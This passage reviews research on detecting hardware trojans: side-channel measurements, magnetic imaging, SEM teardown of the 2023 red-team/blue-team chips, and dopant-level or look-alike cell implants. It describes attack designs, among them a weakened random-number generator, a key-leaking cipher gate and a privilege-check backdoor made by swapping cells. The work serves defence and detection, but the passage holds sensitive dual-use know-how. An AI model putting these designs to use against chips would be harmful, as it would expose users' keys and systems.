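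Lecomte and colleagues found on real hardware that the oscillators' clock periods differed by more than 500 picoseconds between boards and by more than 200 within a board. The 64-bit register's switching lengthened the periods by only 5 to 9 picoseconds. But its presence alone, with its clock off, lengthened the nearest oscillator's period by 150 picoseconds and the others by about 20. They averaged repeated readings to measure the periods to within a fraction of a picosecond, so measurement noise was no longer the main difficulty.

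To deal with variation between boards, they averaged each oscillator's reading over a whole lot and compared the average with that of a trusted lot. In the earlier power example, where a trojan adds 0.1 mW and chips vary by 2 mW, comparing averages would take about 7,200 chips per lot for the difference to be three times its standard error. Local sensors make the task far easier because the trojan's effect is concentrated near one of them.

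Their success rate was the share of altered lots they flagged minus the share of clean lots they flagged. With the oscillators, it reached 100 per cent for the 64-bit register, which took up 0.32 per cent of the FPGA, and stayed above 80 per cent for an 8-bit one. They also held an electromagnetic probe near the chip and averaged 10,000 recordings for each board. This detected the 64-bit register with a success rate of up to 98 per cent, but they could not get high rates for smaller ones. The probe picks up changes in current, so it could not detect an idle register.

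These rates are probably somewhat optimistic. Lecomte and colleagues had only 19 boards for the calculation, so the larger lots shared boards, which they acknowledge reduced the effect of process variation. The oscillators, which used about 3 per cent of the FPGA, also have to be part of the design, so a customer can't add them to a chip bought on the market.

FPGAs are popular for these experiments because a researcher can load the same chip with a clean circuit and then an altered one. The noise and variation are real, but the trojan isn't manufactured into the chip, and results don't always carry over to custom chips. Lecomte and colleagues note that an earlier ring-oscillator method did well on FPGAs, but a test on a custom 90 nm chip only partly confirmed this, possibly because the chip's built-in counter measured less precisely.

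### Sorting chips without a golden one

An inspector who has many chips but no golden one can sort them into groups and tear down one from each. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, sorted chips using magnetic images. Current in a chip's power wiring creates a magnetic field, and a trojan slightly changes the field's pattern. The team placed a thin diamond on the die. The diamond contains defects that glow red under green laser light, and the glow responds to microwaves at frequencies that depend on the local magnetic field. A camera can therefore record the field across an area 3.7 mm wide in a single image of 600 by 600 pixels, which takes one to five minutes.

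*Magnetic Field Fingerprinting of Integrated Circuit Activity with a Quantum Diamond Microscope* (2020) used such a microscope to distinguish patterns of activity on an FPGA. Ashok and colleagues later made the method about 16 times faster and added a neural network that reduces each image to a few numbers. A clustering program then groups similar images without labels showing which ones come from an altered circuit.

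If this worked on a real delivery, it would require far fewer teardowns. If one chip in a hundred were altered and the altered chips formed their own group, two teardowns could be enough, instead of the 299 that random sampling needs.

Ashok and colleagues sorted images of larger test triggers with 87 per cent accuracy. Across all trigger sizes, accuracy fell to 77 per cent, and they missed 37 per cent of the altered images. On a standard set of AES trojans, they achieved 87 per cent accuracy with 2 per cent false negatives. They report detecting triggers as small as 0.5 per cent of the logic, but that figure comes from a single trojan, which they left out of the average. Its trigger lay outside the camera's view, so they detected the trojan from changes in the wiring that supplied the trigger.

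More importantly, they were sorting repeated images of different circuits loaded onto an FPGA, and had not tested how process variation between chips affects the method. In a real delivery, the program might group chips by ordinary manufacturing differences. The inspector would then tear down a clean chip from a mixed group and wrongly clear the rest.

Newer work concentrates on electromagnetic emission. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) notes that most electromagnetic techniques still need golden data or labelled examples. It avoids both by fitting a mixture model, which describes the measurements as a blend of overlapping groups, and looking for signs of an anomaly in the groups. Tahghigh and Salmani had proposed a mixture model for manufactured chips in 2025. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan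 Detection* (2026) examines the frequencies in a chip's emission for trojans that run all the time. *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026) looks for traces of such trojans that persist across scales of analysis.

Testing without a golden chip would help buyers, but an unusual group of signals can also come from a legitimate function the inspector doesn't know about. The best public evidence with detailed results on purpose-made chips still seems to be older work, including Aarestad and colleagues' study of 45 chips and a later experiment with 36.

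### Trojans that escape

Measuring a chip's power use may not reveal a dormant trojan. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan had 18 clean chips made, along with 18 containing a trojan that draws almost no power until someone activates it. While the trojan was dormant, the power use of the two groups overlapped completely, even though the trojan was not especially small. Principal component analysis didn't separate the two groups in simulations of the same design either.

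When Jin and Sullivan switched the trojans on, 16 of the 18 altered chips showed a measurable jump in power, but this was clear only when they compared each chip's power with its own level when the trojan was off. In their simulations, process variation could make a chip with an active trojan draw less power than another chip whose trojan was dormant. They therefore recommend monitoring each chip throughout its working life, with limits set for that chip. This would be valuable against a trojan that leaks data for months, but much less useful against one that shuts a processor down, because the alarm comes only when the payload is already active.

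Fingerprinting also fails if every reference chip contains the same trojan, because the trojan's power draw, however large, becomes part of the average that is taken as clean. Sorting chips into groups doesn't help if the whole delivery is altered, since all the chips would fall into one group. Agrawal and colleagues guard against this by tearing down the reference chips, so their scheme depends on the analysts recognising the trojan. If the analysts overlook a subtle change in doping, they will certify altered chips as golden.

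## Electron-microscope teardown: the 2023 red team and blue team experiment

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports what seems to be the best public test of how well analysts can spot a trojan during a teardown. The researchers photographed four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm nodes under a scanning electron microscope (SEM) and compared the images with layout files that differed from the silicon in 40 places. They found 37 of the differences. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they worked with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office and released their images, design data and software for other groups to use.

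### Altering the drawings instead of the chips

The experiment used four chips that Thorben Moos had designed and had made during a doctorate in Bochum, so the researchers already had both the chips and the layout files. Moos acted as the red team and changed the files, which meant nobody had to manufacture a trojan. The blue team then had to find the differences between the chips and the files without knowing where they were or what to look for.

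Moos imitated an added cell by relabelling one of the chip's logic cells as filler in the file, so that the real chip seemed to have an extra logic cell. Moos imitated a replaced cell by relabelling a logic cell as another type of the same size. The comparison only detects that the file and the chip differ, so it hardly matters which of them was changed. But these were isolated changes at random positions, and together they didn't form a working trojan.

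Each chip had ten changes, evidently four added cells and six replaced ones. The results slide in the team's talk gives this split, as does *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, which describes the published data. Dorschel and colleagues, who later reanalysed the images, also count six replaced cells per chip. An earlier slide in the talk lists six added and four replaced, which appears to swap the two numbers. In total, the blue team therefore had to find 16 added and 24 replaced cells among 3,410,580, or about one changed cell in 85,000.

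### Reaching the transistors

An analyst first has to get the die out of its package. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues did this for a smart card. They cut out the chip with a blade, dissolved the epoxy around it with a few drops of fuming nitric acid, and washed the bare die in acetone and isopropyl alcohol.

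The transistors lie between the metal wiring and the bulk silicon, so the analyst can approach them from either side. Stripping the wiring from the front, layer by layer, is slow and easy to get wrong, because the layers contain several materials that wear away at different rates. A damaged layer can't be restored, so analysts use up spare chips while they work out the right recipe. Vashistha and colleagues estimated that full reverse engineering requires 50 to 100 chips and months of work. That estimate may be high, because they were arguing for a quicker method.

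*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that high-quality images of the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. The full set of images records every wire and via, so the analyst can use it to rebuild the netlist.

Only plain silicon covers the transistors from the back. Puschner and colleagues removed it with a computer-controlled milling machine and then choline hydroxide, an etching chemical. This exposed the underside of the transistor layer, where the lowest vias appear as bright dots against grey insulation and dark silicon. Vashistha and colleagues stopped 1 to 2 micrometres (µm) short of the transistors and photographed them through the remaining silicon. A bare die isn't flat, and its curvature changes during polishing, so their machine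 kept measuring the surface and adjusting the cut to follow it.

Working from the back takes one set of photographs instead of one per layer. The photographs show which cells are on the chip, but not how the wires above connect them. This is often a good trade-off when checking a foundry's work, because anyone who adds or swaps gates has to change the transistor layer. Vashistha and colleagues examined published benchmark trojans and concluded that most would visibly alter that layer. Researchers invented those trojans, though, so they are weak evidence of what a real attacker would choose.

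### How imaging time grows with resolution

An SEM builds up its picture one pixel at a time. It aims a beam of electrons at a spot, collects a signal for a set period, called the dwell time, and moves on. For a die of area *A*, with pixels of width *p* and a dwell time of *d*, the scan takes at least

*t* = (*A*/*p*²) × *d*

Halving the pixel width quadruples the scan time. A longer dwell time makes the image less noisy, but the scan takes proportionally longer.

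Vashistha and colleagues measured this on a 1.5 mm by 1.5 mm die. They kept every image at 2,048 by 2,048 pixels and varied how much of the die each one covered. The pixel widths below are calculated from their settings.

| Width of each image | Width of a pixel | Time at 1 µs per pixel | Time at 3.2 µs per pixel | Time at 32 µs per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 µm | 730 nm | 6 s | 14 s | 2 min 52 s |
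| 500 µm | 240 nm | 54 s | 2 min 5 s | 24 min |
| 100 µm | 49 nm | 22 min 30 s | 52 min 5 s | 10 h 45 min |
| 20 µm | 10 nm | 9 h 23 min | 21 h 42 min | 265 h 30 min |

The quickest scan is useless for this purpose because each pixel is much wider than a via. The slowest takes 11 days for a die smaller than a grain of rice, and Vashistha and colleagues found that it collected more data than they needed. The analyst has to choose a scan speed between the two.

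Their method, Trojan Scanner, is an attempt at that middle ground. They had no layout file for the smart-card chip, so they used high-quality images of it as the reference. They edited other images of the chip to imitate gates that an attacker had added, removed or altered. Software then compared the two sets window by window for brightness, contrast and structure. Noisier images produced more false positives, mostly spots of a few pixels that further filtering could remove. Vashistha and colleagues give no detection rates, so their timings are more useful than their evidence on detection.

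Their advice on sampling is too optimistic. For an order of 1,000 chips, they recommend inspecting 80. If all 80 are clean, they claim 95 per cent confidence that the other 920 are free of trojans. But if only one chip is altered, a random sample of 80 has a 92 per cent chance of missing it. About 36 of the 1,000 chips would have to be altered for the sample to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

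### Matching photographs to the layout

Puschner and colleagues took several thousand photographs, or tiles, each overlapping its neighbours by 10 per cent. A stitching program called MIST matched the overlaps to calculate each tile's position. A chip seen from behind is a mirror image of its layout, so the software also had to flip the coordinates.

Small stitching errors added up over thousands of tiles, so the combined picture came out slightly trapezoidal. Moving, scaling and rotating the layout couldn't make it fit, so the researchers marked the four corners of the chip in the picture and stretched the layout to meet them. Some cells were still a little out of place. According to the instructions for the team's software, emsec's *ChipSuite*, the user should check about every fifth tile by eye and note how far the drawn boxes are from the visible cells. The software uses these notes to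 correct the rest.

The layout file gives the type of each cell and the rectangle it occupies. Once the layout and photograph are aligned, the software cuts out the picture of each cell. This produces millions of tiny pictures, each labeled with the cell type it should show.

### Recognising added cells

The software looks for added cells by checking for vias in every rectangle that the file labels as filler. A logic cell needs vias to connect its transistors to the wiring, while filler contains almost nothing.

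The software first suppresses noise and discards pixels below a brightness threshold. It then looks for round spots that are the right size for vias and stand out clearly from their surroundings. If a supposed filler cell has several such spots, the software flags it. Someone has to set the threshold for each chip, because the software counts noise as vias if the threshold is too low and misses real vias if it is too high.

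### Recognising replaced cells

A replaced cell has vias too, so the software must decide whether it is the right kind of cell. Puschner and colleagues used template matching. They took one picture of each cell type as a template and compared every other cell with the same label against it. A standard measure for this is the correlation coefficient,

*r* = Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)(*cᵢ* − *c̄*) / √[Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)² × Σ(*cᵢ* − *c̄*)²]

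where *tᵢ* is the brightness of pixel *i* in the template, *cᵢ* is the brightness of the same pixel in the cell, and *t̄* and *c̄* are the averages. Two pictures with the same pattern score 1 even if one is brighter overall, and unrelated pictures score near 0. The software shifts one picture across the other, keeps the best score and flags the cell if that score is too low.

Some cell types differ only in a few vias, which make up a small part of the picture, so the wrong cell can still score highly. The researchers added a second comparison for these cell types. The via detector reduces each cell to a mask that shows only its vias, and the software compares the masks. A missing or displaced via then affects the score much more.

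Dorschel and colleagues point out that the software used the first cell of each type it found on the chip as the template. This works well against an attacker who swaps a few cells, because the swapped ones differ from the rest. It would presumably fail if a foundry redrew every copy of a cell type in the same way, since all the copies would match the template. An inspector could guard against this by comparing the template with the full drawing of the cell.

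### What the blue team found

Puschner and colleagues report these results:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 | 3,410,580 |
| Area inspected (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 | 5.951 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 |
| False positives for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 | 21 |
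| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 21 of 24 |
| False positives for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 | 496 |
| SEM time (hours, approx.) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 | 146 |
| Software time (hours, approx.) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 14 |

The blue team found every added cell on every chip. This makes sense because a cell full of vias looks nothing like filler, even in a mediocre image. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told the medical-technology trade fair COMPAMED that an attacker would most likely add cells, so the result is encouraging.

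The team found 37 of the 40 changes overall, including all 30 on the three older chips. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, which also accounts for 360 of the 517 false positives. By the reasoning DARPA's scorers used, a method that detects 90 per cent of changes would find all 30 on the older chips only about 4 per cent of the time, so the true rate on those chips is probably above 90 per cent. On the 28 nm chip, the team found three of the six replaced cells. Because that sample is so small, the result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent.

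Dorschel and colleagues later found all six replaced cells in the same photographs with a better way of comparing vias. The images therefore contained the necessary detail, and the earlier misses don't necessarily mean that 28 nm is too small for the microscope.

A real trojan usually needs more than one altered cell, and the inspector has to catch only one of them. If each altered cell had a 50% chance of escaping detection, independently of the others, ten would all escape about once in a thousand attempts. But the red team placed its changes at random, whereas an attacker would choose swaps between cells that look alike, so the misses would not be independent.

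### False alarms and dust

The software wrongly flagged about one cell in 6,600. DARPA's first-year target for TRUST had allowed false alarms on one unaltered transistor in a thousand. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a cell contains several transistors, but the software's false-alarm rate was clearly low.

An analyst still has to check the software's flags. When the software searched the 28 nm chip for replaced cells, it produced 346 flags, of which three were real. At a minute each, an analyst could check them all in less than six hours. Becker told COMPAMED that the three larger chips had produced a few dozen false alarms, which people could quickly sort out by hand. The table lists 157 for those chips, mostly from the 90 nm one, which is still a manageable number.

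The 90 nm chip had far more false positives than the 65 nm or 40 nm chip, so shrinking features can't be the whole explanation. Image quality, the settings and the range of cell types all affect the result.

Dust and debris also cause false positives. A bright speck on a filler cell can look like a via, and debris on a logic cell can hide part of its pattern, which lowers the cell's score against the template. According to the team's slides, dust or debris affected 161 cells across the four chips. If the software flagged all of them, they account for about three in ten of the false positives.

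In this experiment a dusty cell counts as a false positive because the red team knew the cell was unaltered. Someone inspecting a suspect chip wouldn't know that and couldn't tell from the photograph, so they would have to clean the die and photograph it again, or find the same cell on a second chip. Dust is a bigger problem when the cells are smaller. Endres Puschner, who led the Max Planck part of the team, says in the Ruhr University Bochum release that one speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. Becker suggests working in a clean room.

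### Time, equipment and cost

Photographing the four chips took about ten times as long as analysing the images. The 28 nm chip took 36 hours to photograph, for less than a square millimetre of evaluated cells. The microscope spent only about 0.09 seconds on each cell, compared with 0.27 seconds on the 90 nm chip. These figures are rough because the photographs extended beyond the evaluated area. Still, the shorter time per cell is a reason to think the team could have taken better pictures of the 28 nm chip by scanning it more slowly.

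The hours in the table don't include milling, etching or setting up the software, which emsec advises users not to spend more than a day fine-tuning. The images and layout files for all four chips take up 300 gibibytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and each run takes less than two hours on a modern laptop. Walendy, e7p and Becker write in *Unlocking Hardware Security* that photographing a chip requires advanced laboratory equipment, but ordinary computers can do the analysis.

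A microscope better suited to small nodes would cost several million dollars, Becker told COMPAMED. Becker imagined a specialist company doing the work for a chip designer, who would supply sample chips and the necessary parts of the layout. Because inspection is expensive and destroys the chip, Becker thought it worthwhile only when there was already a concrete suspicion. That is sensible for a commercial buyer, but a government worried about sabotage might reasonably inspect a few chips from every important order, because a well-made trojan would arouse no suspicion beforehand.

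### Changes the experiment couldn't detect

The blue team looked only at the transistor layer and its vias, so the experiment didn't cover changes to the wiring higher up or to the doping.

The researchers checked only the standard-cell area of the die, according to All About Circuits. Many chips also have memory arrays, analogue circuits and custom blocks. These aren't laid out as a grid of labelled cells, so the method wouldn't work on them without changes.

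The four chips all use flat transistors. From roughly the 16 nm node onwards, most manufacturers instead shape part of the transistor into a thin upright fin, and the newest processes use stacked sheets. Backside images might well reveal added cells in these newer chips too, but the experiment did not test any.

Legitimate changes by the foundry could also complicate the comparison. Moos's files matched the chips except for the 40 deliberate changes. Vashistha and colleagues warn that a foundry may reroute wires, add or remove contacts, and sometimes move or resize cells to increase the share of chips that work. They assume the foundry will tell the designer about these changes. But an inspector who suspects the foundry would then have to rely on the foundry's own list of legitimate changes. A cautious designer would ask for that list before production and check each item on it.

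### Room for added cells at 7 nm

The 7 nm contest run by Knechtel and colleagues showed that an attacker can still find room to add cells to modern designs. In the qualifying round, the organisers scored each defence by how much usable space and room for wiring it left an attacker. In the final round, they inserted actual trojans. The contest allowed no violations of timing or manufacturing rules, which limited how tightly the designers could pack the cells.

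Nobody manufactured or photographed the chips in Knechtel's contest, so 28 nm is still the smallest node for which either that contest or this experiment provides a detection rate.

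## Implants that look like the original circuit: doping changes and look-alike cells

Puschner and colleagues' software judged each cell by its vias and its general appearance. Researchers have designed two kinds of trojan that leave both unchanged or nearly unchanged. One changes the doping inside a cell, and the other replaces the cell with one that has the same via pattern but a different function. Nobody appears to have manufactured either kind, so the evidence comes from simulations, a test chip and photographs of unaltered cells.

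### Changing the doping

Doping makes silicon either n-type, with spare electrons that carry current, or p-type, which conducts through the gaps left by missing electrons. A standard cell contains both. In an inverter, one transistor can connect the output to the supply voltage, which stands for 1, and another can connect it to ground, which stands for 0. The input turns one on and the other off.

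In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Georg Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed switching the type of doping in small parts of a cell. Some of the altered transistors then conduct all the time and others never do, so an altered inverter, for example, outputs 1 whatever its input. The metal wiring, the transistor gates and the outlines of the doped regions stay exactly where the layout puts them. Doping a smaller part of a transistor's area weakens it without disabling it.

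A foundry could make such an implant by changing only the masks that control doping, without finding room for extra gates or routing new wires. Some companies already use a similar trick legitimately, to mislead rivals who try to copy their chips from photographs.

### A predictable random-number generator

Becker and colleagues' main target was a random-number generator modelled on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Encryption software uses such numbers as secret keys, so anyone who can predict them can read the messages. The generator produces each 128-bit number *r* by encrypting a 128-bit value *c* with AES, using a 128-bit key *K*:

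*r* = AES_*K*(*c*)

The generator keeps changing *c* and *K* and regularly refreshes them with noise from a physical source. An outsider trying to guess *r* has 2^128 possibilities to try.

The trojan fixes all of *K*, and all but *n* bits of *c*, at values the attacker knows. This leaves only 2^*n* possible outputs. Becker and colleagues tried *n* = 32:

2^32 = 4,294,967,296

A computer making a billion guesses a second would try them all in just over four seconds. The numbers look random to anyone who doesn't know the fixed values, because AES turns even very similar inputs into unrelated outputs. They passed NIST's standard suite of randomness tests.

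The attacker fixes a bit at a constant value by changing four of the 32 transistors in the flip-flop that stores it. With *n* = 32, the trojan alters 128 + 96 = 224 flip-flops, or 896 transistors in total. The other 28 transistors in each flip-flop keep switching, so power use stays close to normal.

Intel's designers left scan chains out of the generator because an intruder could use them to attack it. Instead, the generator tests itself whenever the chip starts up by running a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of four outputs with a stored value. A wrong set of outputs has about a one in four billion chance of giving the right checksum, but Becker and colleagues point out that an attacker could use simulation to search for fixed values that give it. The self-test would still catch ordinary defects, so it would seem to be working normally. A longer checksum would presumably have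 made the search much harder.

A buyer could catch the 32-bit version by looking for repeated numbers. If a generator has *N* equally likely outputs, the chance of at least one repeat reaches 50 per cent after about 1.18√*N* numbers:

1.18 × √(2^32) ≈ 77,000

A sound 128-bit generator would have to produce about 2 × 10^19 numbers to reach the same chance. The attacker can avoid this test by fixing fewer bits, but then has more guesses to make. With *n* = 64, a buyer would need about five billion numbers to have an even chance of seeing a repeat. The computer would take 585 years to try every possibility, as with the 64-bit trigger, but a state with a million such computers could do it in about five hours.

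### A cipher that leaks its key

Becker and colleagues also altered a protected cipher circuit. An ordinary cipher circuit uses slightly different amounts of power for different data, so someone who measures its power use can often work out the key. The protected circuit calculates each signal together with its opposite, which keeps the number of 1s constant, and a random bit decides which wire carries which.

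The trojan changes the doping in two cells of a single gate. The gate still produces the correct output, but for one combination of data it lets current flow straight from the supply to ground. It then uses about twice as much power as a clean gate, even at 10 GHz. The random bit doesn't affect this extra power, so the protection fails.

In simulation, the attacker's power predictions for the correct key had a correlation of up to 0.997 with the circuit's power use. The same analysis revealed nothing about a clean circuit's key. For someone who didn't know about the trojan, several common attacks worked no better on the altered circuit than on the clean one. Ordinary functional testing can't find this trojan because all the outputs are correct.

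A real attack would be much harder than the simulation. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), an extended version of the paper, explains that the simulated recordings contained no measurement noise and nothing from the rest of the cipher. The attacker would also have to get close enough to measure the chip's power, so the trojan is a more obvious threat to a smart card than to a processor in a guarded building.

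### Is doping really invisible?

Becker and colleagues first called their trojans "practically invisible" to anyone photographing the chip, then "very close to invisible" in the extended version of their paper. In both versions, they concede that a dedicated setup might identify the type of doping, but call this impractical for a design with millions of small transistors. They had only simulated circuits, so they had no altered chip to examine under a microscope.

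Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, examined a chip that three of them had designed to frustrate copying. *Diffusion Programmable Device* (Shiozaki, Hori and Fujino, 2014) describes the design. The chip's cells all look the same in the layout, but their doping determines which logic function each one performs. Experiments confirmed that the cells worked. The test chip was made in a 180 nm process and had ten versions of the cell, with ten copies of each. Sugawara's team polished it from the front down to the contact layer, where the lowest vias meet the transistors.

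Dopants are hard to see because there is only about one dopant atom for every 242 silicon atoms. The team instead used passive voltage contrast, a technique that engineers already use to find faults in chips:

1. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the surface, and a detector counts them. The more electrons it counts, the brighter the pixel.
2. At a suitable beam energy, more electrons leave the surface than arrive, so the surface becomes positively charged.
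3. Other electrons flow in through the silicon to replace them. A contact on a large conducting region gets plenty, while a contact on a small, isolated region gets few and stays more positive.
4. A positive contact pulls some of the escaping electrons back. Fewer reach the detector, and the contact looks darker.

Doping matters because it sets the size of the conducting region. Each transistor sits in a well, a larger area of silicon with its own type of doping. Where n-type and p-type silicon meet, current flows easily in only one direction, so the boundary can isolate a contact from the silicon around it. There are four combinations of doping and well, and Sugawara and colleagues found that each had its own brightness if they magnified the image enough:

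| Magnification | p-type in p-well | p-type in n-well | n-type in p-well | n-type in n-well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 400 times | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| 1,500 times | black | white | black | black |
| 6,000 to 30,000 times | white | dark grey | black | light grey |

In a normal transistor, the doping is the opposite type to the well. Becker's altered inverter has n-type doping in an n-well, where the doping should be p-type. At 1,500 times magnification, a contact that should look white would therefore look black, which is enough to raise suspicion.

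Sugawara's result refutes the general claim that doping is invisible, but it doesn't cover every change Becker's team proposed. The test chip apparently had no weakened transistors, which keep the right type of doping but over a smaller area. The cipher trojan uses weakened transistors, but it also has transistors with the wrong type of doping, so Sugawara's method might still detect it.

### What a doping check costs

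Telling all four combinations apart takes four times the magnification of the simpler check, so each image covers a sixteenth of the area. The estimate that the contact layer takes up to 16 times as much effort to image as a metal layer is based only on the resulting number of images. At the lower magnification, the contact layer takes about as much effort to image as the lowest metal layer.

The 2015 journal version of *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* estimates the number of images for an AES circuit of about 15,000 gates. With the usual gaps between cells, it would occupy 411,000 square micrometres. An image at 1,500 times magnification covers 63 by 84 micrometres, so the number of images is

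411,000 / (63 × 84) ≈ 77

At the higher magnification, covering the circuit takes about 1,230 images. Vashistha and colleagues' microscope took 14 seconds per image at one of its middle settings. At that speed, the lower-magnification scan would take about 18 minutes and the higher-magnification scan just under five hours.

Sugawara and colleagues expect the number of images per gate to stay the same on more advanced processes. If so, a chip with 100 million gates would need about 516,000 images at the lower magnification, which would take one microscope 84 days, or 8.3 million at the higher magnification, which would take 3.7 years. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* therefore describes detection as possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice for large designs on advanced processes.

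That judgement is fair for a whole chip, but an inspector with the layout could start with the random-number generator and the cipher circuits, where a few altered transistors do the most damage. Checking those could take only a day or so of microscope time, plus the work of exposing the layer. An attacker who expected this could put the trojan elsewhere.

The experiment was far from a test of detection, because the team knew what was on the chip and did not have to find a few altered cells among millions. The 180 nm node was also already old. The method is also sensitive to its settings. In *Passive Voltage Contrast for Dopant Calibration*, Johnson, Arnold and colleagues (2026) compared beam conditions on a standard sample of doped silicon and found that the contrast depended very strongly on the beam's energy and on the working distance, the gap between the microscope's lens and the sample.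 A detector that was more sensitive to slow electrons worked over a wider range of settings.

A doping check would probably also need its own sample, because Puschner and colleagues milled away the silicon on the back of their chips. Passive voltage contrast relies on that silicon to supply electrons, and it needs the contacts exposed from the front.

### Measuring how alike two cells look

In a March 2026 study, Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the 2023 photographs to find out whether the blue team's misses at 28 nm came from poor pictures or from cells that were too similar.

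They first mapped the vias in each type of cell. Their software took 50 copies of the cell, found the bright spots in each picture, lined the copies up and kept the spots that appeared in most of them. Dust and noise rarely affect the same place in many copies, so this removes most false vias and restores most missing ones. Someone then checked each map by eye, and fewer than one in ten needed correcting.

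To compare two maps, the software slides one over the other until as many vias as possible match. Two vias match if they are less than half the chip's minimum feature spacing apart. The similarity score is

score = 1 − (matched vias / all distinct vias in the two cells)

This is the Jaccard distance, a standard measure of how much two sets differ. A score of 0 means the patterns are the same, and 1 means they have nothing in common. Dorschel and colleagues illustrate it with two versions of an OR gate, a gate that outputs 1 if any input is 1. Twelve vias match. One version has one further via and the other has three, which makes 16 in all:

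score = 1 − 12/16 = 0.25

Swapping these two cells wouldn't help an attacker, because both compute the same function. To assess the danger, Dorschel and colleagues scored only pairs with different functions and the same width, since a cell of another width wouldn't fit into the original cell's space without further changes.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.65 | 0.626 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
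| Pairs with a score of 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Most similar pair | XOR and XNOR | XOR and XNOR | constant 1 and constant 0 | inverter and buffer |

In nearly all the closest pairs, one cell outputs 1 whenever the other outputs 0. Four of the five indistinguishable pairs at 28 nm are inverters and buffers (a buffer passes its input on unchanged). The fifth is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same.

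The mean score is a poor measure of risk because an attacker will choose the most similar pair available. One pair with a score of 0 therefore matters more than a hundred with a score of 0.6. By this standard, the 90 nm library is more exposed than the 65 nm one, despite having the highest mean.

The five pairs at 28 nm involve nine types of cell, because one buffer belongs to two pairs. The 28 nm chip from 2023 contains about 9,600 cells of these types, or 0.7 per cent of its 1.47 million cells. An attacker could reverse the output of any one of them without changing the pattern of vias.

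### Why a perfect result still leaves a gap

The new method found all 24 replaced cells from the 2023 experiment, but it can't detect a swap between the most similar cell types.

Dorschel and colleagues' software compares each cell with the map for its labelled type and with the maps for other types of the same width, and flags the cell if another type fits clearly better. Suppose the layout labels a cell as type A, which has ten vias, and type B has only eight of those ten. If the cell is type A, it scores 0, a perfect match, against A and 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 against B. If a speck of dust adds a false via, the scores rise to 0.09 and 0.27, but A still fits clearly better. If someone has put a type B cell there instead, B fits better and the software flags the cell.

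If A and B have the same ten vias, each cell of either type gets the same score against both maps, however good the photograph is. The software can either pass all these cells and miss every swap, or flag them all. For the XOR and XNOR pair at 28 nm, flagging them all would produce 5,727 flags on the 2023 chip, and an analyst could not settle any of them by looking at the same vias again.

The red team's random swaps in 2023 evidently didn't include pairs like this. Dorschel and colleagues tested the similar pairs by counting, across every real cell of both types, how often the software mistook one type for the other. At 90 nm, the 2023 template matching missed almost all swaps among the ten closest pairs. The new method missed almost none, except for the closest pair, which it couldn't tell apart. At 28 nm, it failed on the five pairs with a score of 0 and did much better from the sixth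 onwards. At 65 nm, it missed about half the swaps for two pairs and about a fifth or fewer for the other eight.

It also raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65 nm chip, where the 2023 method had raised six, because it mistook bright marks in the photographs for vias. It raised fewer false alarms than the older method on the 90 nm chip (30 instead of 136) and the 28 nm chip (91 instead of 343), but more on the 40 nm chip (16 instead of 11). An analyst who knew which method was better for each chip would have found all 24 replaced cells with 138 false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues recommend keeping both methods.

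### Two swapped cells in a processor

To see what an attacker could do with such swaps, Dorschel and colleagues laid out Ibex, a small open-source processor core, using the same 65 nm and 28 nm cell libraries as the 2023 chips. A processor like this lets the operating system, but not ordinary applications, read protected memory and change important settings. A few logic gates allow or block each request.

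Swapping two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the answer always yes, so any program could read secret keys or bypass the checks on the startup software. The swaps required no new wiring. Dorschel and colleagues verified the altered layouts in timing simulations but didn't manufacture or attack them. The 2023 dataset already had pictures of nearly all the cells, which showed how the altered chips would look from the back.

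This trojan has no trigger, so it is easy to find by running a test program that tries to read protected memory. The read would succeed when it should fail. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a version with a trigger would need significantly more swaps.

They conclude that the backdoor is undetectable in images of 2023 quality. This is convincing at 28 nm, where they swapped inverters and buffers, but less so at 65 nm, where no pair has a score of 0. If their method missed each of the three XOR and XNOR swaps half the time, and the misses were independent, it would miss all three only one time in eight. The analyst would still have to separate the real alarms from thousands of false ones.

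### The cells or the pictures?

Dorschel and colleagues argue that better pictures alone won't solve the problem, because the cells themselves become harder to tell apart as features shrink.

Images of the vias cannot distinguish every pair of look-alike cells. At 28 nm, five pairs still looked the same after averaging 50 copies, which removes most of the noise. A sharper image would not separate them, because their via patterns are identical.

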